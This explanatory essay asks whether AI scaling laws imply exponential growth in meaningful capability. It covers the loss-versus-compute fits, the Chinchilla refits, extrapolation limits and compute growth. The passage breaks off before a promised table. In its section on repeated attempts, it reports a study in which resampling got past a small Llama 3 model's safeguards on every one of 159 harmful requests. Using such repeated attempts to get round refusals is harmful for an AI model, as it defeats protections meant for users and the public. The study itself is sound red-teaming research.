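# Do AI scaling laws show that socially meaningful AI capability grows exponentially?

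## Scaling laws, exponential growth and the argument that connects them

An AI scaling law is a fitted relationship between the resources used to train a model and how well the model predicts its data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made the best-known early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction errors shrank smoothly as model size, data and computing power grew.

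Scaling laws are based on measurements of prediction errors. People now cite them to support the much larger claim that what AI can do, how many people use it or how far it changes society is growing exponentially. That claim requires further premises about computing budgets, test scores, workplaces and economies, and each premise needs its own kind of data.

### Loss and compute

A language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows.

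Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, so lower is better. For language models, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave the correct token a 5% chance every time would have a loss of about 3.0. At 22% the loss would be about 1.5, and at 100% it would be zero. Researchers often compute loss on text kept out of the training set, as Kaplan and colleagues did, so that a model cannot do well just by memorising.

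Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. For ordinary language models a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need roughly 33 hours for the job.

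### Power laws and exponentials

A power law has the form y = a·xᵏ, where k is constant. Multiplying the input x by a fixed factor multiplies the output y by a fixed factor. Exponential growth has the form y = a·bᵗ, where t is time. The quantity y grows by the same factor in each equal period, so its doubling time is constant. The input is the base in a power law but the exponent in exponential growth.

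The input doubles from each row of the table to the next. The last column shows the loss as a share of its starting value, calculated with the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for compute.

| Input | Rising power law (input squared) | Exponential (2 to the power of the input) | Falling power law (exponent −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.966 |
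| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.933 |
| 8 | 64 | 256 | 0.901 |
| 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 0.871 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 4,294,967,296 | 0.841 |

In the second column, every doubling of the input multiplies the output by four. In the exponential column, the multiplier grows with each doubling, from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The falling power law falls by about 3.4% with each doubling, so cutting the loss in half takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on how to read these results, takes the same figure from the 2020 charts, where reducing the loss from 6 to 3 requires a millionfold increase in compute.

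### Why the two get confused

Much of the confusion comes from logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios (10, 100, 1,000) instead of equal amounts (10, 20, 30) as on an ordinary axis. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power law into log y = log a + k·log x, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponential becomes log y = log a + t·log b, which is also a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows calendar time on an ordinary scale.

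The scaling-law chart has compute on its horizontal axis, not time, so a straight line on it doesn't show exponential growth over time. A reader who has learned that "straight on a log chart means exponential" will still see an exponential in both charts. A given amount of compute gives the same point on the scaling-law chart whether it is spent next month or in thirty years. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calls the classical law static because it relates loss to the compute required, while the speed at which that compute becomes available is a separate quantity with its own rate of growth.

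When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it plotted the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest against compute, with accuracy on an ordinary percentage scale and compute on a logarithmic one. A straight line on this chart means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. As Forethought notes, this shows steeply diminishing returns, even though it looks like steady progress. The line's slope on the page doesn't show how quickly accuracy improves either, because plotting software often stretches the axes until the line runs from one corner to the other.

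If companies raise their spending fast enough, a measure that improves only a little with each extra dollar can still improve quickly from year to year. Forethought finds AI progress impressive over time but unimpressive relative to the resources used.

### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the route from scaling laws to exponential change in society looks like this.

1. Loss falls as a power law in training compute. Controlled experiments can support this. Researchers train a model family, meaning models that share a recipe and differ only in scale, and fit a curve to the losses, as Kaplan and colleagues did and as DeepMind's "Chinchilla" team did with a revised formula in 2022.

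2. Training compute grows exponentially over time. Here the evidence is historical: records of past training runs, chip production, electricity supply and budgets. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put recent growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Projecting that forward is partly a judgement about what companies will go on paying for.

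3. Lower loss brings greater ability on tasks. To check this, researchers give models with known losses the same downstream tasks, such as exam questions to answer or faulty code to repair, and see how closely the scores track the losses.

4. That ability grows exponentially on a meaningful scale. This takes a series of measurements over time, plus some reason to believe that "twice as capable" describes a real difference. A student who goes from 40% to 80% on an exam has doubled the score, and few teachers would conclude that the student now knows twice as much. One candidate for a better scale is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate.

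5. Ability on tests carries over to real work. Evidence for this has to come from workplaces. Useful sources include trials that give an AI tool to some workers and withhold it from others, and reviews of whether a model's code or reports are good enough for a client to accept.

6. Adoption and social effects follow. Usage records, surveys and company revenue bear on adoption. Effects show up, if at all, in figures for productivity, prices, employment and the like, which come out late and mix AI with everything else that happened in the same year.

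A person can believe in exponential progress without accepting the whole list. They could ignore loss, plot some direct measure of ability against the date, and argue from the shape of that curve. The number of users could also grow exponentially for a while because prices fell, even if the models did not improve. These are respectable arguments, but they don't rest on scaling laws, so finding fault with the laws does not weaken them.

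Exponential growth in one quantity on the list also doesn't imply exponential growth in the next. Exponential growth in compute could produce linear growth in ability, and linear growth in ability could produce exponential growth in economic value.

### Altman's three observations

The clearest published version of this argument is *Three Observations*, which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted in February 2025. The first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Altman says these resources are mainly training compute, data, and inference compute, which is the computing power a finished model uses when it answers. He writes that spending any amount of money appears to bring continuous and predictable gains, and that the scaling laws behind these gains are accurate over many orders of magnitude.

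In the second observation, Altman writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price per token, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compares this with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months. This is about 1.6-fold a year.

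Third, Altman claims that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature", so he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

If the resources behind the best model grow tenfold every year, their base-10 logarithm rises by one each year, so on Altman's first observation intelligence rises in a straight line. If each extra unit of intelligence multiplied its economic value by ten, value would rise exactly as fast as resources, and investors would only keep pace with their own spending. "Super-exponential" is a stronger claim, under which the multiplier itself grows, for example from tenfold to twentyfold to fortyfold. If that holds, value eventually exceeds cost by any chosen margin, and investing exponentially more money makes sense.

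Altman takes scaling laws to imply that intelligence follows a logarithmic curve, not an exponential one. The exponentials in his post come from investment, falling prices and the value that people get from each further step in intelligence. His argument depends most on the last of these, for which he offers no data.

The logarithm is a fair approximation to the fitted curves, at least over a limited range. In the last column of the table above, each doubling of the input lowers the loss by a nearly constant amount, between 0.030 and 0.034. But loss is not intelligence, and Altman names no unit for intelligence. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the essayist Mike Brock (2026) objects that "linearly increasing intelligence" means something only on a scale where equal steps are equal amounts. He draws a comparison with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one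 another. The step from topaz to corundum roughly doubles the hardness, and the next step, to diamond, roughly quadruples it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, has stated the connection very differently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". That sentence goes from loss to exponential ability in one step. Altman and Amodei may still be describing the same history. If a quantity grows tenfold a year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so one person could call the growth exponential and another could call it steady, depending on the scale each has in mind, and neither passage specifies one. Amodei was more guarded in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where he made the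 forecast conditional on "the exponential" continuing, which he called uncertain though backed by a decade-long record.

### Ability, use and effect

Altman's third observation is about value, which depends on much besides the model. Socially meaningful capability is ability that changes what people and institutions can do in practice, as distinct from a model's loss or test score. Assessing whether AI has it requires distinguishing between ability, use and effect.

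A model's ability, its use and its effect can each change while the others stay the same. In a town's planning office, for example, a model may have the ability to check building applications against the local rules accurately enough for an official to rely on it. Use is the share of applications that staff run through the model. The effect might be that applicants get their permits sooner, or there might be no effect if every application still has to wait for a committee that meets once a month. A price cut can raise use with no change in ability, and a much better model can go unused because the office has no budget for it or no permission to share its files.

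In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a similar sequence: methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and adaptation. In his example, the capability is the language model, the product is a code editor built around it, and early adoption is individuals making simple apps. He stresses the gap between models and products, and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful.

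People who expect very rapid change make the distinction too. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei described one fast exponential in what models can do and another, which follows from it, in their spread through the economy. He expects models to spread faster than any earlier technology, but he still expects this to take time, because large companies have to get new tools approved by their lawyers and security teams and working with their old software. Narayanan and Amodei disagree much more about speed than about whether the stages are separate.

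OpenAI calls the shortfall "capability overhang" and defined it in two ways in January 2026. One OpenAI document describes it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical user employs them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. A firm could close the first gap by having every employee use the most advanced features all day, but the second would remain large if the extra output were worth little to anyone.

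## What a scaling law shows and over what range

The first of the six premises, that loss falls as a power law in training compute, has the strongest evidence. Researchers can test it in fully controlled experiments, and many teams have done so since 2020. Each team's experiments determine the curve well for the range of model sizes it trained. Beyond that range, formulas that fit the same data about equally well can predict quite different losses.

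### How researchers make a scaling law

A team first chooses a model architecture, a mixture of training text and a training procedure, and keeps them fixed. Most published scaling laws for language models come from models that use some version of the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. The team then trains dozens or hundreds of models with different numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and records each model's final loss. It picks a formula with a few unknown constants and finds the values that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses. To test the formula, the team uses it to predict the loss at a larger N and D, then trains a model of that size and compares its actual loss with the prediction.

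Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, popularised the formula that most teams now use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues take to be the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. After the words "She ordered a", the next word might be "coffee" or "taxi", and no amount of training can remove that uncertainty. The second term is loss from the model's limited size, the third is loss from its limited training, and their sum is the excess loss. If a team divides its compute well between N and D, the excess loss falls as a power law in compute, with the exponent αβ/(α + β).

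### The 2020 and 2022 measurements

Kaplan and colleagues used simpler formulas. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted a separate power law for each resource, assuming that the others were plentiful:

- parameters: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- training tokens: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
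- compute: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop-days of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each

The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the parameter trend over six, and the data trend over a little more than two. The team saw no sign of the trends bending at the upper end of these ranges. None of the three formulas includes a lower limit on the loss.

The fits also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers prioritized model size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

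Hoffmann and colleagues checked the advice with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes on each. At each budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, and the best size is where loss is lowest. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the results. The three methods put the best model size in proportion to compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 paper. For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model about 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 implies one about 32 times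 larger.

To test this, the team took Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. They estimated from their fits that the best model size for that budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts, despite being a quarter of the size. The team warned that some test text might have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set, but Chinchilla also did better on most of the exam-style tests.

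The formula shows that the smaller model, Chinchilla, did better because Gopher had too little training data for its size. With constants that a later team refitted to the same experiments, Gopher's excess loss is about 0.05 from limited size and 0.13 from limited training data, for a total loss of 2.00. Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.08 from each source, for a total loss of 1.97.

Both teams had smooth curves that fit their data well, yet they gave developers very different advice. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it as a run nears its end. The 2020 team used one long schedule for lowering it in every model and recorded losses partway through, when the rate was still high, so the losses for short runs were higher than they could have been. Later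 researchers also attributed some of the difference to smaller choices, such as whether to count the parameters that store the vocabulary.

### Where the curves part

The table compares the formulas at 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The first two rows lie within the range of both teams' experiments. The teams used different text and split it into tokens differently, so the shapes of their curves are more comparable than the exact levels.

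| Parameters | Compute (operations) | 2020 formula, no floor | 2022 formula, original constants | 2022 formula, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.87 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.61 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.08 | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.65 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.31 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
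| 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 0.83 | 1.72 | 1.83 |

Up to 10 billion parameters, the losses predicted by the formulas differ by only a few percent. At 100 billion, the loss predicted by the 2020 formula is already below both estimates of the floor, and it keeps falling towards zero as the parameter count increases.

The curves look alike at the top of the table because a power law with a floor can look like a shallower one without a floor. On the refitted curve, the excess loss (the part above the floor) falls with an exponent of about 0.18. At 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, the excess makes up 28% of the total loss, so the total falls with an exponent of about 0.18 × 0.28, or 0.05, which is the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured. As models grow, the excess shrinks while the floor stays fixed. At 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the excess is only 3% of the total, and doubling the compute lowers the loss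 by 0.4% instead of the 3.4% that an exponent of 0.05 would give.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) states that its trends must eventually level off because language has non-zero entropy. It also reports a contradiction between two of its laws. If a developer increased the data as slowly as the paper recommends, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper estimates that the two laws cross at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the scale could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher took about 6,700 petaflop-days, so developers were close to the estimated crossing point within two years.

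A floor on loss does not imply a limit on ability. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor might be a more meaningful measure than loss itself, and that even a small reduction in that distance could greatly improve quality. Checking whether it does requires measuring performance on tasks, which the loss curve does not show.

### How uncertain the constants are

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 2022 fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot from the image file. They then fitted the same formula to those runs.

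| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (loss floor) | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α (parameters) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β (tokens) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original constants fitted the recovered data poorly for two reasons. The published paper rounded β to 0.28, which shifted the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed the second mistake.

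It also explained the impossibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, that the 2022 paper gave for the exponent linking the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and the 2022 team had probably done fewer than 500. Their refit gave a range about 50 times wider, but it supported the paper's main advice. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the paper's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the faulty constants imply about 70.

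The two sets of constants come from largely the same experiments, and for a model with a billion parameters they give the same loss to two decimal places. At a trillion parameters, the predicted losses differ by 0.08, which is more than the entire excess loss remaining on the refitted curve. Halving the excess loss would take about 49 times as much compute on the refitted curve and 88 times as much on the original one.

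Some of this uncertainty arises because a change in one constant can offset a change in another. B is five times larger in the refit, but β is larger too, and the two changes nearly cancel out within the range of the data. The standard error on B is more than half its estimated value.

### What the researchers hold fixed

A scaling law's constants apply only to the model family it describes. Kaplan and colleagues noted that theirs depended on the vocabulary and on how they split text into tokens, so the numbers had no fundamental meaning. Broader patterns are more likely to hold in other settings. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on a different set of web pages and on computer code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

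A scaling law has to be fitted again for each new architecture. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later ones, so their loss followed a different curve. More careful measurements of LSTMs would not have revealed the transformer's curve. Likewise, a law fitted to today's transformers can't show whether a better design will be found.

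Running out of data is another case. No model in the 2022 experiments went through its whole dataset even once, so D in the formula means new text. By the paper's estimates, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. If the supply of new text stopped at 20 trillion tokens, the third term would stay at about 0.03 on the refitted curve, however large the model became. Reusing text might help, but the formula has no term for it. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that training may depend more on the number of steps than on the amount of unique text. If so, developers could keep lowering the loss by reusing data, provided it was good and varied enough.

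*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for achieving the lowest loss on a given training budget. Many developers train a small model on far more text than this ratio suggests, because small models cost less to run.

The scaling law covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. This later training can change what the model does, but the law's formula doesn't include its effects.

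### Reinforcement learning and answer-time compute

One of the later stages is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests. Performance is measured as a success rate or a reward, so researchers have to fit separate curves for it. The public record is shorter than for pretraining. OpenAI's o1 results, described above, were an early example. Their straight line can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

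Developers can also use more compute when a finished model answers, by letting it reason for longer or try many times. Researchers have found a power law for repeated attempts, but it has a different origin from the one in training. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines why this power law appears. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Yet across a set of problems, the measured failure rate often falls only as a power law.

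The hardest problems cause the difference. Suppose that p, the chance of solving a problem in one try, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a test's problems. The average failure rate after k tries is then 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one try, about 9% after ten and about 1% after a hundred. The model soon solves the easy problems, leaving those it almost never solves. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law in k exactly when the number of very hard problems follows a power law in p near p = 0.

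They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had tried to get chatbots to answer. One model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, did not follow a power law on the harmful requests. Repeated attempts got past its safeguards on every request, so no hard cases remained to slow the improvement. The exponent depends on the mix of problems in the test as well as on the model, so a different test can give a different exponent or no power law. A problem also counts as solved in these curves if any attempt succeeds, so the gain is useful only to someone who can pick out the correct answer.

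### Why power laws arise

There is no accepted explanation for the power laws in training. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues called them "especially mysterious" and wrote that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust them. A good theory would help with extrapolation by identifying the conditions the laws depend on.

The most common explanation for why loss follows a power law is the distribution of words and facts in text. A few appear constantly and a great many appear rarely, in a pattern that is itself close to a power law. If a model learns the common ones first, each further improvement has to come from rarer ones, and the loss also falls as a power law, with exponents that depend on the text.

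Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether loss can follow a power law when the training data contains none. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and generated sequences by moving randomly along the links. Neither the network nor the sequences contained power laws, but when small transformers learned to predict the next point, their loss still fell as a power law in both model size and data. In the language experiments, leaving the loss floor out of the fitted formula could make an exponent look less than half its real size. The researchers also criticised the Chinchilla formula because it often fitted their results much worse than other methods and has little theory behind it.

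Liu and Gore go further and argue that the exponents are the same for all of today's large language models: one-third for model size, one-third for data and one-sixth for compute. New data, designs or training methods would change only the coefficients, such as A and B in the Chinchilla formula. They cite Chinchilla's data exponent, which is 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in the refit, both close to one-third. They also found a good match with Farseer, a family of models that another team trained. If they are right, halving the excess loss at the best allocation always takes 64 times as much compute within a family, and better data, designs or training methods give a one-time reduction in the compute needed without making the curve steeper.

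One proposed explanation for the data exponent involves softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. To become nearly certain of an answer, a model has to push its scores further and further apart. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, analyzed this in a simplified model. If s is the spread of the scores, the loss is proportional to 1/s, and training increases s at a rate set by the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s². The spread therefore grows as the cube root of training time, and the loss falls as one over that cube root. In Pythia, a public family of language models, they found this growth in some of the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use.

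This work is recent, and the findings don't all agree. Barkeshli and colleagues measured exponents of about 1.03 for size and 0.75 for data on their random network, and the size exponent changed steadily as they simplified the language. Liu and Gore suggest that the exponents may depend on the data early in training and settle at one-third later. They call universality a hypothesis that needs more testing. Part of their evidence comes from the same recovered Chinchilla runs as the refit, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

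### How far small experiments can be trusted

Developers rely on scaling laws because a mistake in a large training run is expensive. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how much developers can learn from very small models. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the results on models with up to 268 million.

Careful tuning of each run's settings, such as the learning rate, mattered more than anything else. When the team tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. About 8% of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. So a scaling law describes the best result at each size,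 and a team that tunes carelessly can get a wrong curve or miss the law.

With good tuning, the laws held about one order of magnitude beyond the data. Further out, the predicted loss depended mostly on the estimated floor, which varied widely when Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with different samples of runs. This affected their comparison of two places to put the layers that keep a transformer's internal numbers at a steady scale. The pre-norm design had the lower loss at the sizes they trained. Fits that allowed each design its own floor predicted that the other design would overtake it at larger sizes, while fits with a shared floor predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead. The small models had not come close enough to a floor to show which assumption was right.

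Two formulas can fit the same data equally well but differ in accuracy outside the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas on the Farseer models. The Chinchilla formula and a modified version of it each explained 99.5% of the variation in the fitted data, but far outside the fitted range, the original's error was about three times as large as the modified version's.

### Trusting the curve beyond its data

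There is good reason to trust a scaling law some way past its data. Few regularities in complex systems hold over eight orders of magnitude, and it would be a coincidence if a scaling law that did so ended just where a team's budget ran out. The Chinchilla team predicted the best model size for a training run with about 190 times the compute of their largest fixed budget, and the model they built did better than its predecessor. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) groups scaling laws with simple empirical laws of physics, such as Kepler's for planets and Hooke's for springs. Astronomers used Kepler's laws successfully for decades before Newton explained them.

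A law can fit every measurement taken and still fail outside the measured range. Under Hooke's law, a spring's stretch is proportional to the force on it, until the force is large enough to bend the metal permanently. Measurements with light weights fit the law but don't show where that point is. Similarly, the data behind the 2020 scaling law showed no bend in the trend, but the formula was already well off at the scale developers reached soon afterwards. The paper argued from the entropy of language that a limit must exist, which the fitted line alone could not have shown.

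The 2022 success was also narrow. The team had only two comparable runs at the larger scale and none at scales in between, and they mainly tested how to divide a compute budget. A developer can divide the budget well even with a poor estimate of the loss floor, E, because E is the same however the budget is split, but a prediction of the loss itself depends directly on E. The team also saw the best model size start to curve away from a power law at the highest budgets.

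How far the curve can be trusted therefore depends on how far it is extended. Extending a well-tuned fit tenfold, within one model family and with enough fresh data, has worked repeatedly. A hundredfold extension has worked in one notable case. The result of a millionfold extension depends mostly on the choice of formula and the estimate of the floor. At the roughly fivefold annual growth described earlier, training compute increases a hundredfold in less than three years and a millionfold in between eight and nine years.

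## How a power law in compute becomes a trend over time

A scaling law has no term for time, so turning it into a trend requires a second relationship, one that describes how fast developers increase their compute. That relationship is the second of the six premises.

### Combining the two curves

Suppose excess loss, the part of the loss above the floor, follows a power law in compute (C), with constants A and a:

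excess loss = A × C^(−a)

Suppose also that compute grows exponentially from a starting value C₀ at a rate g, with time t in years:

C = C₀ × e^(gt)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

excess loss = (A × C₀^(−a)) × e^(−agt)

The term in brackets is the initial excess loss. The excess then shrinks by the same percentage every year. Total loss is the excess plus the floor, so it falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Compute is the only quantity in the derivation that grows exponentially, while loss decays exponentially towards the floor.

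The speed of the decay depends on a multiplied by g. Researchers measure a in experiments, but g depends on what developers buy and build. If developers stopped increasing their compute, g would be zero and successive models would have the same loss, even though the scaling law still held. The loss also wouldn't decay exponentially if compute grew by a fixed amount each year. If developers used ten units of compute in year 10, 11 units in year 11 and so on, a tenfold increase would take until year 100, and the next one until year 1,000.

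A halving takes 1/a doublings of compute, so the time in years is 1/a divided by the number of doublings per year. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, halving the loss requires 20 doublings, a millionfold increase, which takes ten years. With the Chinchilla team's original unrounded exponents, halving the excess loss requires an 88-fold increase, which takes a little over three years.

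| Yearly growth in compute | Halve total loss, 2020 formula | Halve excess loss, original 2022 constants | Halve excess loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Moore's law, as Altman states it) | 30 years | 9.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2-fold | 20 years | 6.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 4-fold | 10 years | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 5-fold (International AI Safety Report) | 8.6 years | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
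| 12-fold (compute and algorithms together) | 5.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |

The same scaling law gives a halving time of 8.4 years or 1.6 years, depending on how fast the inputs grow. The second column is the least realistic because the 2020 formula has no minimum loss.

Chinchilla's excess loss was about 0.156 on the refitted curve. If compute had then quadrupled every year, with the same kind of model and enough new text, the excess would have fallen to about 0.045 after five years. The yearly drop in loss would have shrunk from 0.034 in the first year to 0.013 in the fifth.

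One divided by the excess loss would rise exponentially in this example, by 28% a year for as long as compute kept growing. One divided by the total loss would rise by only 6% over the five years. Both measures describe the same models, and we can't tell from the loss data which is closer to what people mean by ability.

Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, derives a similar result for a developer whose power supply stays fixed while efficiency, meaning useful operations per unit of time and power, keeps doubling. With an exponent of 0.048, reducing the loss to 68% of its starting value would take about 3,000 times the computing capacity or training time if efficiency never improved. It would take about 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years, and about six years if it doubled every six months. However, Lu's equation has no floor, and the example ends at a loss of 0.68 per token,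 far below the floor of 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for Chinchilla's text. Faster efficiency gains would still shorten the time needed to reduce the loss, but the estimates of 20 and six years may not hold.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox*, written for Forethought in January 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the same curves in terms of the resources needed to improve accuracy, which he defines as one divided by the loss. On the 2020 formulas, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of the accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely consider a method practical when the resources it needs grow that steeply. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each brought a visible improvement, but each took about 70 times as much compute. Ord argues that in most fields people would expect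 a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take the need for another 70-fold increase as a sign that the approach was failing.

Ord also supplies most of the reply. When the scaling laws appeared, the largest AI experiments cost little by a big company's standards, so developers could raise their spending thousands of times over. At fourfold growth a year, compute increases 70-fold in about three years, which cuts the excess loss on the refitted Chinchilla curve by slightly more than half. A developer who can afford this makes rapid progress over time but gets a poor return on each unit of compute. The investment may still be profitable, because a better model's financial value could rise much faster than its accuracy. Ord calls the companies' quadrupling of their infrastructure every year an impressive feat of logistics, but counts it as a cost, not a benefit.

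The size of Ord's exponents depends on how accuracy is measured. If accuracy means one divided by the excess loss, the compute required on the refitted curve rises as roughly the sixth power of accuracy, which is still steep but well below the 20th power. Ord also takes the Chinchilla results' departure from a straight line on logarithmic axes to mean that returns are even worse than a power law. However, a power law with a floor produces the same bend, even though the excess loss still falls with compute with the same exponent.

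### Spending, chips and algorithms

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, which reach the same result with fewer operations. It can grow because developers spend more, chips do more operations per dollar, or researchers find better algorithms, and these factors multiply. Forethought uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, in which training compute grew fourfold each year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Effective compute therefore grew about 12-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for a little over 40% of that growth.

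Those estimates date from before 2025. With the more recent figure of fivefold annual growth in compute and the same rate for algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year.

The fivefold annual growth in compute comes from both larger budgets and better chips. If chips give 1.6 times as many operations per dollar each year, the pace of Moore's law as Altman states it, spending on the largest training runs must grow about threefold a year. The split varies from year to year with chip prices and the length of training runs, but at any plausible rate of chip improvement, most of the growth has to come from larger budgets.

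In Ord's account, better algorithms cut the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, which fits Liu and Gore's hypothesis that new methods change only the coefficients. If this is right, the derivation above still holds with effective compute in place of compute.

Some improvements don't fit that description, because they save more at larger scales. The Chinchilla team's correction to the 2020 advice is a good example. Consider two developers who each start with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. As their budgets grow, one follows the 2020 advice and puts most of the extra compute into a bigger model, while the other increases parameters and tokens equally. The refitted formula gives these results:

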